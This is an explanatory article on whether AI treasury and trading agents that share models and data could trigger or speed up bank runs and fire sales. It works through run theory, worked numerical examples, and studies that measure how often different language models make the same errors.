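# AI agents in corporate treasury and trading, and the risk of financial runs

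## What a run is and what AI treasury and trading agents do

A financial run happens when many holders of claims payable on demand withdraw at once, each partly because the others may do the same. AI agents can now move some of this money themselves. Treasury agents can shift a company's cash between accounts, banks and funds, and trading agents can place orders or rebalance a portfolio. If many of these agents use similar models and respond to the same news, they might withdraw from the same bank or sell the same bonds within minutes of each other, and so cause the failure each was trying to avoid.

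### Cash on demand, loans for years

A bank lets depositors withdraw their money whenever they like and lends most of it out for years. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022) explains why this is useful, drawing on a 1983 model by the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig. Savers don't know when they will need cash, but they rarely all need it on the same day, so a bank can keep a little in hand and lend the rest. The model also shows that a rumour that too many savers are about to withdraw can cause a run even if it is false, because depositors who believe it rush to withdraw their own money.

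Suppose a bank holds $10 million in cash and $98 million in sound loans, and owes its depositors $100 million. It is solvent by $8 million, but if it has to sell loans this week, buyers will pay only 75 cents on the dollar. If depositors withdraw $20 million, the bank pays half from cash, sells about $13 million of loans to raise the rest, and survives. If they withdraw $40 million, it must sell $40 million of loans to raise $30 million, which leaves $58 million of loans against $60 million of deposits. The bank is now insolvent, even though every borrower is still paying. It becomes insolvent once withdrawals exceed $34 million. A depositor who expects withdrawals to stay below that can safely stay, but one who expects more has reason to hurry, because if everybody leaves, the bank can raise only $83.5 million and the last depositors in line get nothing. Economists call this strategic complementarity,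 meaning that each person has more to gain from an action when more people take it.

The 75 cents is the price in a hurried sale. Krogstrup, Sangill and von Sicard (2024) point out in *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* that a bank facing slow withdrawals has time to find other funding or sell assets without rushing, while fast withdrawals can make it fail before it does either. The speed of withdrawals therefore matters separately from their size, and speed is what automation most obviously changes.

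A fire sale is a forced, hurried sale at a lower price than a patient seller would get, and its losses spread beyond the seller. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes how withdrawals force quick sales, which cause losses and push prices down further, and how the lower prices then strain other institutions. If a second bank holds the same bonds, its cushion against losses shrinks even though none of its customers has left. Its depositors may then withdraw their money too. In the United States, the number of banks halved in the three years after 1930, in many cases because of runs, and fear of further runs drained deposits from the banks that remained.

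Fire sales are not automatic, though. Many of the largest US banks hold much of their easily sold reserve in bonds that are now worth much less than their book value. In *Funding Risks*, a chapter of the same report, the Federal Reserve expects these banks to borrow against the bonds rather than sell them and book the loss. They can do this only as long as someone will lend to them.

### Why company cash is the cash that runs

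Diamond and Dybvig's remedy was deposit insurance. Depositors with a state guarantee have no reason to join the queue, so it never forms. In the United States, the guarantee covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, for each type of account ownership. Any amount above that is an uninsured deposit. The limit still stood in September 2026, when Wack reported on a group of community banks planning to offer cover above it (*Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?*, 2026).

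The $250,000 limit on deposit insurance is generous for households but close to irrelevant for companies. More than 99% of accounts were below it in December 2022, according to *Options for Deposit Insurance Reform* (2023), a report by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the scheme. A firm with $50 million in its payroll account has $49.75 million uninsured, and would need accounts at 200 banks to insure all of it directly. The FDIC acknowledges that businesses find it hard to spread payment accounts over several banks. Some use reciprocal deposits, in which a network of banks splits a large balance into insured pieces, but this funding costs banks more than ordinary insured deposits. A small share of accounts therefore holds a large amount of uninsured money that depositors could withdraw in a run. Uninsured deposits peaked at 46.6% of all US deposits in 2021, and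 runs by their owners triggered the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. They totaled $7.6 trillion at the end of 2025, though as a share of bank assets they were well below their 2022 peak.

Bills introduced in Congress in March 2026 would raise the deposit insurance limit to $5 million for accounts that pay no interest at certain banks and credit unions, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Lawmakers introduce deposit insurance reform bills* (2026). That would help a mid-sized firm make payroll, but it would do much less about the largest balances. The FDIC judged in 2023 that a limit in the millions would leave many of those balances exposed, and that their sudden withdrawal could destabilise parts of the banking system.

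The other main place companies keep cash is in money market funds, which hold short-term debt. Companies use shares in these funds like cash and can redeem them daily. The funds have a milder version of the bank's problem. If redemptions exceed a fund's cash, the manager must sell debt in a market with few buyers, and the investors who stay bear the cost unless the fund charges those who leave. The severity of this problem depends on what the fund owns. Of the $7.7 trillion in US money market funds at the end of 2025, $6.4 trillion was in government funds, which hold only government and agency securities and loans secured by them. Investors have seldom fled these funds. Prime funds also lend to banks and companies. Prime funds sold to institutions have historically been the most vulnerable, and they now hold 3% of money market fund assets.

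The Association for Financial Professionals' *AFP Survey Finds Stablecoins Remain Peripheral to Liquidity Strategies* (2026) covers 309 US treasury professionals, whose organisations kept an average of 42% of their short-term investments in bank deposits. A further 19.5% was in government money market funds, according to survey extracts published by Crane Data (2026), a money market fund news service. A nervous treasurer is therefore most likely to move money from a bank into a government fund, which makes banks more exposed than these funds when treasury agents act together.

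### A treasury agent's day

A manufacturer might have $80 million spread over several banks. Before the office opens, its AI agent collects the balances, reads upcoming invoices and payroll from the company's ledger, and forecasts that the company will need $22 million that week. The finance team wants another $10 million kept as a buffer, which leaves $48 million to invest. The agent compares the banks' deposit rates with the yields on money market funds. It then checks the options against the company's investment policy, which might cap the balance at any one bank, rule out banks below a certain credit rating, and allow only government funds. It moves the money, and moves some back if a bill falls due early. PYMNTS's *Why CFOs Are Letting AI Agents Touch Their Cash* describes systems like this, which sweep surplus cash into money market funds or overnight deposits and move it back when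 payroll or an unexpected payment requires it.

Now suppose that one afternoon a rating agency downgrades one of the banks to just below the policy's minimum rating. The agent withdraws all the company's money from that bank. Its instructions don't mention runs, and the withdrawal is prudent for the company. But three in four organisations in the survey have a written investment policy, and any with the same minimum rating would withdraw that afternoon too. This could also happen without AI. An agent mainly removes delays, such as having to phone the bank or a treasurer deciding to wait until Monday.

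Using an agent may also remove a reason to stay with a bank. When asked how they choose a bank, 81% of the treasurers named the overall relationship, 60% credit quality, 54% counterparty risk and 51% the interest rate. An agent can easily get the last three from a data feed, but it would struggle to assess a relationship that way. Krogstrup and colleagues expect loyalty to weaken as banking goes digital, and they imagine AI tools that instantly reallocate deposits according to interest, perceived safety or diversification. Such an agent would rank banks by the very factors that change in a crisis.

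How much such a system does alone depends on its design. J.P. Morgan, which sells treasury services, has published a fictional account of a morning in which an agent detects that a supplier has switched invoicing currency and calculates that this would create a $2.3 million mismatch. The agent collects three quotes for a hedge and queues the trade, which a human approves in nine seconds because it falls within limits the company authorised beforehand. In the same story, a simulation shows the company breaching a loan condition in 12% of 4,000 scenarios, and the software recommends drawing on a credit line. The chief financial officer holds off because she thinks the assumptions look outdated.

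### A trading agent's day

A trading agent reads company announcements and market data overnight and estimates which assets will rise or fall. It then decides how much of each to hold, sends orders, and watches its losses through the day. Public's *Cash Management* (2026) describes a modest retail version, a brokerage agent that moves a customer's money between brokerage, bond and Treasury holdings on conditions the customer sets.

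The sizing step matters most for runs. A common rule divides a fixed risk budget by the asset's recent volatility. An agent with a budget of $1 million a day holds $100 million of an asset whose price typically moves 1% a day. If daily moves double to 2%, the limit falls to $50 million, so the agent sells half its position even if its estimate of the asset's value hasn't changed. When many agents do this together, their selling moves prices, which raises measured volatility again and leads the agents to sell more.

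Markets differ from banks because every seller needs a buyer. Investors cannot all sell at once, and when many try to, the price falls. Depositors don't need a buyer to withdraw, so all of a bank's customers can ask for their money in the same hour, at full value, until the bank stops paying.

### Three kinds of software

"AI agent" covers systems that reach decisions in quite different ways, and a result about one may not hold for another.

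Fixed-rule software follows the rules written into it, such as withdrawing funds if a rating drops below a set minimum. Two firms act alike when they have bought or written the same rule, and anyone with access to the code can tell in advance that they will.

A Q-learning agent learns by trial and error which action has paid best in each situation. It keeps a score for every action and, after each try, nudges the score towards the result:

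new score = old score + learning rate × (payoff − old score)

(With several steps to plan, the payoff also includes the discounted score of the best next action.) Suppose leaving money in a bank has a score of 1.05, withdrawing has a score of 1.00, and the learning rate is 0.1. One bank failure that pays nothing cuts the score for staying to 0.945, so the agent now withdraws. Unless it sometimes experiments, it keeps withdrawing, because it no longer observes what staying would have earned. Such agents come to resemble each other because they have similar payoffs and histories.

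An LLM agent uses a large language model to reason about a situation described in words and decide what to do, without needing to practise in that situation first. *From Prompts to Payments*, a policy brief based on a Bank for International Settlements working paper, describes experiments in which a general-purpose model acted as a cash manager in a system where banks settle payments one by one. The experiments tested whether it would keep a precautionary buffer, put urgent payments first when money was short, and weigh fast settlement against the cost of borrowing. LLM agents from different vendors may run on the same underlying model, or on models trained on much the same text, without their customers knowing.

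Sellers of commercial treasury products describe them as combining a model that forecasts cash or flags risks with fixed limits that govern what happens next. Companies can therefore act alike because they use the same model or because they set similar limits. If a widely used model rates a bank as riskier, that rating can trigger rules that many companies wrote separately.

### Copying, and acting alike without copying

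Herding means copying what others do even when one's own information points the other way. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) imagine 100 investors deciding whether to invest in an emerging market. Twenty think the investment is worthwhile and 80 do not. If the first few to decide are optimists, some of the pessimists will infer that those investors know something and follow them, until most of the 100 have made an investment they would have rejected if they had pooled their views.

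Investors can respond in the same way without copying one another. When interest rates jump, shares become less attractive, and investors everywhere sell some without looking at what others are doing. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding" and regard it as efficient, which is reasonable when everyone is responding correctly to a real change but less reassuring when the common factor is an error in a shared model. They treat bank runs as a separate case, because a depositor who sees a queue may learn nothing about the bank's loans and still be right to join it, since the withdrawals themselves can cause the bank to fail.

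Writers on AI and finance often confuse herding, in which traders copy each other, with traders independently making the same decision. J.P. Morgan warns that a misclassification shared by many companies' agents could create "herd behavior", but in the example each agent makes the mistake alone. If AI traders in an experiment refuse to follow the crowd, that is evidence against herding, but it doesn't show whether they would all sell on the same headline. Market records seldom show whether human traders were copying each other, because nobody can observe their motives. With software, a researcher can delete the other traders' actions from the input and run the decision again to see whether it changes.

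### Four links from a signal to a run

For AI agents to cause a run, or make one much worse, four things have to hold together.

1. **The agents get the same signal.** A downgrade or a plunging share price reaches everyone within minutes. Much of what moves a company's cash on an ordinary day, such as its own payroll and invoices, reaches only that company.
2. **They decide alike.** It isn't enough for the agents to notice the same thing if half of them withdraw and half sit tight. In the example bank, the owners of just over a third of the deposits had to choose the exit.
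3. **They have authority to act fast.** An agent that can only recommend is as slow as the person who approves. That person may not be slow, however: J.P. Morgan expects that staff flooded with alerts could end up rubber-stamping them.
4. **Their joint action causes losses that prompt more of the same.** If the bank can meet the withdrawals from cash, or patient buyers absorb the sales, the episode ends as a busy afternoon. It becomes a run when the first withdrawals force sales at a loss and the loss gives the remaining depositors, human or automated, their own reason to go.

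## Theory: when shared signals turn withdrawals and sales into a run

Whether depositors run on a sound bank depends partly on what they know about the bank and partly on what each thinks the others have seen. Economists modeled this for human depositors long before software could make the decision. Their models give fairly definite predictions about what happens when many decision-makers start interpreting the same signal in the same way.

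### One bank, two outcomes

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, built their model around three dates. At the first, each person deposits one unit, which the bank puts into projects. Projects left alone until the third date pay R, which is more than 1, while projects stopped at the second date only give back the original unit. At the second date each depositor learns privately whether they need their money now or can wait. The bank has promised a fixed payment r, a little above 1, to anyone who withdraws at that point, and it pays people in the order they arrive until it has nothing left. Those who wait share whatever remains. If a fraction f of deposits leaves early, each person who waits receives

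R × (1 − r × f) ÷ (1 − f)

or nothing, if the money has already run out.

Take R = 1.5 and r = 1.1, and suppose that 20% of depositors need their money early. If only they withdraw, waiting pays 1.46 and withdrawing pays 1.10, so everyone who can wait does. If 85% withdraw, waiting pays only 0.65, so those who could wait do better by withdrawing too. Withdrawing becomes the better choice once about 73% of depositors do so. The projects carry no risk in the model and are equally good in both cases, and nobody has learned anything bad about them.

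Both outcomes are equilibria, so no depositor could do better by acting differently unless others did too. The model does not specify how likely each outcome is. Diamond and Dybvig suggest that depositors might base their decision on anything they all observe, such as a bad earnings report, a run on another bank or even sunspots. A risk score from a widely used AI model could have the same effect, even if it were inaccurate, provided each depositor knew that the others were looking at it too. Holding easily sold assets does not make a bank immune. *Bank Runs*, a later extension of the model, adds such assets and finds that runs can occur under weaker conditions than in the original.

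With the numbers above, a bank could prevent a run by announcing that it will stop paying once 50% of deposits have gone. Waiting then pays more than withdrawing, whatever the others do, so nobody who can wait withdraws and the bank never has to stop paying. This works less well when the bank doesn't know how many depositors need cash. If 60% need it on a given day, the limit locks some of them out, and a company among them might miss payroll. Deposit insurance avoids this problem, but only for the balances it covers.

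### Why small disagreements leave one outcome

A theory with two possible outcomes can't give the probability of a run. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) avoids this problem in a model of speculators who bet against a fixed exchange rate. If all the speculators see the state of the economy exactly, then in a middle range of conditions an attack succeeds if everyone joins and fails if nobody does. If each speculator instead sees the economy with a small error of their own, a single critical level replaces that range, and speculators attack only when the economy is weaker than that level. Economists call such models global games.

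An example in Morris and Shin's survey *Global Games* (2000), adapted here to a bank, illustrates the reasoning. A depositor who leaves gets zero, and one who stays gets h, the bank's health, minus the share of other depositors who leave. If h is above 1, staying is better whatever the others do, and if h is below 0, leaving is better. In between, depositors may all stay or all leave, as long as everyone sees h exactly.

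Each depositor now gets a slightly different reading of h. Anyone who reads a number below 0 leaves. Someone who reads exactly 0 expects half the others to have read something lower and to leave, so staying pays about −0.5 and this person leaves too. So does anyone who reads slightly more than 0, which raises the cutoff for leaving, and the argument repeats from there. The same reasoning lowers the cutoff for staying, which starts at 1. The two cutoffs meet at 0.5, however small the errors in the readings are. Depositors who skip this reasoning and assume that any share of leavers, from none to all, is equally likely will make the same choice.

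Between 0 and 0.5, everyone leaves even though they would all be better off if everyone stayed, so runs in this range are still panics. Bad news about the bank now sets them off, whereas in Diamond and Dybvig sunspots might have.

Goldstein and Pauzner, in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, applied this approach to Diamond and Dybvig's bank. The standard proof did not carry over directly because it requires strategic complementarity throughout, meaning that each extra withdrawal always makes withdrawing more attractive. In this model, that is true only until the bank runs out of money. After that, each additional person in the queue lowers everyone's chance of being paid, which makes withdrawing less attractive. Goldstein and Pauzner showed that complementarity until the money runs out is enough, at least when the errors in the signals follow a uniform distribution.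 Every depositor who can wait has the same threshold and withdraws if their signal falls below it. The threshold rises with the payment the bank promises to those who leave early, so more generous withdrawal terms make a run more likely.

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) objects that a probability worked out in this way is only as credible as the economist's assumptions about the signals. In a modern run, depositors learn from official disclosures, private networks and chatter that the run itself is shaping, and no simple error term describes that very well.

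### When the signals become nearly identical

AI could make depositors' signals more alike by making each signal more accurate or by giving all depositors the same signal, including its errors, and the consequences differ between the two cases.

If each depositor's own error shrinks, there is still one threshold, but withdrawals rise more abruptly around it. In Goldstein and Pauzner's model, the share of patient depositors who run goes from none to all over a band twice as wide as the largest possible error. Suppose the bank's health is measured on a scale of 0 to 100. If readings can be wrong by up to 10 points, the band is 20 points wide, and each one-point decline within it makes another 5% of patient depositors run. If readings can be wrong by only 1 point, the band is 2 points wide and each one-point decline makes another 50% run, so a single piece of news can cause withdrawals that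 would otherwise have been spread over weeks.

If everyone gets a common signal and knows that it is common, the two outcomes can come back. Morris and Shin's survey gives each player a public signal, whose error has standard deviation τ, as well as a private one, whose error has standard deviation σ. In their example, the model is sure to have a single outcome only if

(σ² ÷ τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²) ÷ (σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π

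With τ at 0.1, σ has to be below about 0.034 for there to be a single outcome. If the public signal becomes twice as accurate, the private ones must become roughly four times as accurate to keep it that way. A risk score that every treasury agent receives is a public signal in this sense, while what a treasurer hears in conversation with the bank's relationship manager is a private one. A company that replaces those conversations with scores may understand its bank better and still help restore the conditions in which almost anything can trigger a run.

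Public signals also carry more weight than their accuracy justifies. Suppose τ is 0.1 and σ is 0.02, so a sensible estimate of the bank's health gives the public signal only about 4% of the weight. Based on accuracy alone, an undecided depositor's private signal would need to improve by only 0.04 times the fall in the public signal to offset it. By Morris and Shin's formula, it must improve by 1.4 times the fall, about 35 times as much, because the depositor knows that everyone else has seen the bad public signal too.

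Greater correlation between signals does not by itself make runs larger. Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026), in *Similarity of Information in Games*, describe two depositors who each get a good, middling or bad signal. The signals become more correlated when it is rarer for one depositor to get a good signal while the other gets a bad one, but in this example middling signals are also paired with good ones more often. A depositor with a middling signal then thinks the other is less likely to be worried, and the largest run possible in the model gets smaller.

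In Basak and colleagues' account, the range of possible runs depends on how likely a depositor thinks it is that others have seen the same information. When that likelihood rises, the largest possible run grows and the smallest one shrinks. A regulator should therefore want depositors' information to be more varied if it expects the worst outcome and more alike if it expects the best, but the theory doesn't settle which to expect.

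### Ninety depositors and one bank

Simple arithmetic is enough to show how much a shared AI model matters, even when no depositor reacts to any other.

A hypothetical bank has assets of 100, of which 20 is cash and 80 is loans that it could sell in a hurry at a 30% discount. It owes depositors 90 and has equity of 10. It pays the first 20 of withdrawals from cash. After that, it has to sell 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 of loans for every 1 it pays out, at a loss of 0.43. Its equity can absorb the losses on a further 23.3 of withdrawals, so the bank becomes insolvent once total withdrawals pass 43.3.

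Ninety depositors hold 1 each, and each has a 10% chance of withdrawing today.

| How depositors decide | What breaks the bank | Chance | Average withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each separately | 44 or more of the 90 withdraw | about 1 in 10²⁰ | 90 × 0.1 = 9 |
| Three AI models, 30 depositors each | At least two models recommend withdrawal | 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% | 3 × 30 × 0.1 = 9 |
| One AI model for all 90 | The model recommends withdrawal | 10% | 90 × 0.1 = 9 |

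When depositors decide separately, the number who leave averages 9 with a standard deviation of 2.8. A count of 44 is more than 12 standard deviations above that average, so the bank is safe for any practical purpose. When all the depositors follow one shared decision, the bank fails one day in ten. Average daily withdrawals are 9 in every row, so a supervisor who watched only that figure would miss the difference in risk.

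Adding a second supplier doesn't necessarily reduce the risk. If two AI models served 45 depositors each, either could cause the bank to fail on its own, since 45 withdrawals exceed the breaking point of 43.3. The chance that at least one recommends withdrawal is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, nearly twice the risk with a single model. The risk depends on whether any one model controls enough money to push the bank past its breaking point, here 48% of deposits. With nine models serving ten depositors each, the risk falls to about 0.09%. Real AI models are neither independent nor identical, but researchers can measure how similar their decisions are.

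So far, each agent in the example has ignored what the others might do. Suppose now that the agents know three AI models serve the bank's depositors, and that one agent's assessment of the bank has just turned negative. It should expect the 29 others on its model to withdraw too. There is also a 19% chance that at least one of the other two models recommends withdrawal. If exactly one does, 59 others withdraw, and those who stay recover about 78 cents on the dollar from the remaining loans. If both do, 89 withdraw and nothing is left. The expected cost of staying is 0.18 × 0.22 + 0.01 × 1, or about 5 cents on the dollar, far more than a few days' interest. If the others had been deciding separately, the agent could not have inferred anything about them from its own assessment, and staying would have cost it practically nothing.

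An agent that does this calculation will withdraw because of a doubt it could otherwise have ignored, and so will other agents on the same model that have the same doubt. The chance of withdrawing rises above 10%, and the average rises above 9. The effect can also work the other way, because an agent with a favourable reading can be more confident that others have one too. An agent that treated its own choice as determining what every copy does would compare everyone staying with everyone leaving, and stay. In standard game theory, an agent can't reason this way, because each player takes the others' choices as given. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models do.

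### Why AI might make crises faster and more abrupt

Jon Danielsson, of the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann, of the Bank of Canada, have made the best-known argument that AI will worsen financial crises. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), they use a game-theoretic model and conclude that AI amplifies existing weaknesses in the financial system, such as leverage and opacity. They expect crises to become faster and more severe, and they think the likelihood of one depends directly on how effective the authorities are. Danielsson's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), give a more recent version of the argument.

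The argument starts from the premise that financial institutions pursue profit on perhaps 999 days in 1,000 and care about survival on the remaining day. When a shock arrives, an institution has to decide whether this is that day. If it is, the institution should sell or withdraw at once, before everyone else; if not, it should hold its position or even buy. The best choice depends on what the majority will do, so each institution tries to guess that and do it first.

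AI finds patterns in data faster than people can, so institutions that use it hesitate less over an ambiguous signal and may act on weaker evidence. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and institutions buy data from the same few vendors, so their systems are likely to interpret a shock in the same way. When one system pulls back, prices move, and other systems treat the move as information and follow, without any communication between them. In Danielsson's account, liquidity drains away within minutes to hours of a shock, while the official response takes days to weeks.

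The theory above supports much of this, but not every version of the claim. Smaller errors narrow the band over which depositors leave, and common data acts as a public signal. But in Morris and Shin's example the threshold stays at 0.5 however accurate the private signals become, so greater accuracy makes runs more sudden without causing them at healthier banks. The models produce more runs only if something else is added, such as a shared error or a public signal strong enough to bring back two possible outcomes.

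Two parts of the argument are also in some tension. Danielsson and Uthemann list superior information processing among the ways AI amplifies a crisis, but Danielsson warns in his slides that AI has the least to go on when a crisis comes, because there are few past crises to learn from. If AI systems misjudge a crisis in different ways, their actions should spread out and the exit should be slower. The danger remains only if they err together, so the argument depends mostly on shared mistakes. Danielsson's claim that most institutions will end up running the same few models, which could lead to such mistakes, is a forecast about the market.

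Speed seems to be the stronger part of the argument, although the simplest models leave it out because everyone in them decides once, at the same time. Speed matters because a hurried sale brings a lower price. If the example bank had a few weeks to find buyers and could sell its loans at a 10% discount, it could raise 20 + 72 = 92 and pay all 90 depositors in full. At a 30% discount, it fails once withdrawals exceed 43.3.

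Official support may be less dependable when software decides whether to withdraw or sell. In the currency example in Morris and Shin's survey, a credit line for the central bank makes an attack less likely purely by changing what speculators expect, even if the bank never draws on it. That works on an AI agent only if the agent takes the credit line into account. All these models also assume that players calculate correctly and expect others to do the same, which may not be true of AI agents. *Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, and *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) test this assumption by having AI agents play games of this kind.

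### A fund that has to sell

Bank runs have a counterpart in markets, in which borrowing forces investors to sell. For example, a fund has assets of 100, equity of 10 and debt of 90, and keeps its assets at ten times its equity. If it loses 2, its assets fall to 98 and its equity to 8. To get back to ten times its equity, it must cut its assets to 80, whatever it thinks of them. It therefore sells 18, nine times what it lost.

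Suppose that selling pushes the price down in proportion to the amount sold:

fall in price (%) = 0.05 × amount sold

The 0.05 would be smaller in a deep market and larger in a panic. The sale of 18 lowers the price by 0.9%. If the fund gets the old price for what it sells, the remaining 80 loses 0.72, and the fund has to sell nine times that, or about 6.5. The next two rounds bring sales of 2.1 and 0.7. Later sales shrink toward zero, bringing the total to about 28 and the price fall to 1.4%.

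If a second fund has the same holdings, rule and initial loss, the two funds together sell 36 in the first round, which lowers the price by 1.8%. Each loses 1.44 on what it still holds and has to sell another 13. By the time the selling stops, each fund has sold about 46 and the price has fallen by about 4.6%. Doubling the number of funds more than triples the price fall, because each fund also reacts to the other's sales. With three such funds, the second round of selling is larger than the first. Even if only the first fund had lost 2 initially, its opening sale would cost the second fund 0.9 and force it to sell 8.1.

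The funds in this example need a common model of risk, but they don't need AI. AI would matter if it led more funds to hold the same assets or follow the same rule for cutting positions. It could also remove buyers. Danielsson's slides describe institutions on the same model all selling together with nobody buying, so the price falls further than the news warrants. In the formula, that means a number well above 0.05.

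### The case for accurate agents

Some runs are a good thing. Goldstein and Pauzner distinguish panics from efficient runs, in which the bank's projects have such poor prospects that depositors are better off if it closes. An agent that recognises such a bank early and moves its owner's money does what a careful treasurer should. Owners of uninsured deposits also have a reason to monitor the bank, and the prospect of losing large deposits gives managers a reason not to take reckless risks. Diamond and Dybvig acknowledged that deposit insurance can affect the risks a bank takes when outsiders can't observe them.

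Better information also protects sound banks. In Morris and Shin's example, as recast above, the share of depositors who leave depends on how far the bank's health is from 0.5, relative to the size of the errors. If a bank's health is 0.7 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, about 16% of its depositors misread its health badly enough to leave. With a standard deviation of 0.05, almost none do.

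The same improvement in accuracy hurts a bank at 0.3, which would be worth staying with if everyone stayed. The share of its depositors who leave rises from 84% to practically all. By this calculation, more accurate agents help banks that are clearly sound and cause those that are merely fragile to fail. Which effect is larger depends on how many banks are in each group, which can't be determined from theory.

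Early withdrawal works as discipline only if it is gradual. If the example bank loses 5 a week for four weeks, it can pay the whole 20 from cash without selling any loans, and its managers have a month to raise capital or cut risk. For withdrawals to be spread out like this, depositors must differ in their thresholds, needs for cash or information. Ninety equally accurate agents with the same threshold would all leave in the same week, and the bank would fail as soon as it learned of its problem.

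In markets the case for AI is probably stronger, since somebody can profit by stopping a fire sale. Danielsson says that an AI system that decides to stay will not sell, may buy, and is then a stabilising force. In the example with two funds, the price fell by 4.6% after a loss that had taken only 2% off the value of their holdings. An agent with spare cash and no debt would have a good reason to buy if it could see that the further fall came from forced selling. If such agents bought half of what the two funds sold in each round, the price would fall by 1.4%, the same as with one fund. These agents could use the same AI model as the sellers, because the sellers are acting on their debt limit, whatever they think the assets are worth. But if the shared model undervalues the assets, the agents will hold back, and the price will keep falling until it attracts a buyer who doesn't use the model.

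## Measurements of how alike different AI models decide

The example bank with ninety depositors was in danger only when many of them followed the same model. Real AI models fall somewhere between identical and independent, and researchers have measured how similar they are by comparing their responses to quizzes, forecasting questions, company transcripts and trading scenarios. The most important measurement for runs is how often models make the same mistake, because a shared mistake can drain a sound bank.

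### From hiring to bank deposits

Formal work on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, began with hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that two firms can each have good reason to adopt a more accurate shared ranking of candidates and both end up worse off. Suppose three candidates are worth 6, 3 and 0 to an employer. Each firm's own ranking is correct 40% of the time and random otherwise, while the shared algorithm is correct 43% of the time. The firms hire one person each, in random order. The firm that hires first gets 4.29 on average with the algorithm and 4.20 with its own ranking. If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets 3.00 on average, because its rival has already taken the top name. If both use their own rankings, it gets 3.12, because the two lists often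 have different names at the top. Sharing the algorithm therefore lowers the firms' combined average from 7.32 to 7.29, even though each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does.

That loss is tiny, and later work suggests monoculture may not do much harm in hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared algorithm that combines many independent assessments can match or beat a market where every firm uses a different algorithm.

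This is less reassuring for deposits. Employers lose when a shared algorithm leads them to hire worse people, so a better algorithm solves the problem. A combined model might also judge banks better than any single model does, but if all treasury agents followed it, they would still withdraw on the same day.

### Separating shared mistakes from shared accuracy

Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will agree on at least 81% of them even if their mistakes are unrelated. Raw agreement is therefore a poor measure of monoculture. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

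On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are tempting to anybody, including people. Part of the excess may therefore come from the questions and would also appear among human test-takers.

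On the larger leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same underlying architecture. On the smaller one, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their mistakes about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy. This may be because good models get the easy questions right and tend to miss those with a particularly tempting wrong answer. That explanation would not reassure a bank, since an ambiguous rumour is the same kind of question.

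Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, turned correlated mistakes into a more intuitive number. If N agents have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth this many independent ones:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Copies of one small model had a correlation of 0.70, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Across four different small models the correlation was 0.40, so ten agents were equivalent to 2.2. Adding more agents barely raises these numbers. At a correlation of 0.40, the ninety depositors would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones, which puts them between the one-model and three-model versions of the example bank.

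These correlations probably overstate the problem, because each question had only two answers and came from a test built around popular misconceptions. But the same study compared models before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that raters prefer. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the error correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80, while accuracy rose only from 64% to 67%. The training itself seems to have made the mistakes more alike, since the test was the same and accuracy barely changed. Most commercial models go through some version of this training.

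*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher figure. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This is hard to interpret because Spiro defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. If all three models rightly give an event a 10% chance and it happens, each is off by 0.9, so their errors match even though none of them reasoned badly. Spiro compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from other studies with different questions.

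### Similar wording and different scores

Different models also give similar answers when there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and scored how close the answers were in meaning, where a score of 1 is identical. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82.

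Jiang and colleagues compared these scores with those of pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two metaphors about time will look more alike than a metaphor and a recipe. They measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and 20% to 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. Schaeffer's team also found that 80.5% of the metaphors in its own sample compared time to a river. Neither team collected answers from people, who may make the same comparison just as often.

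Trading agents must turn text into decisions, and models differ more in how they do this than their similar prose might suggest. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave models from seven companies identical instructions to score 1,946 earnings calls on thirteen measures. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the calls was only 0.52. It was 0.32 for how much integrity a company's culture showed, and 0.23 when the models had to count specific words and divide by the length of the text. It was 0.85 for sentiment, which is probably the measure a trading agent is most likely to use.

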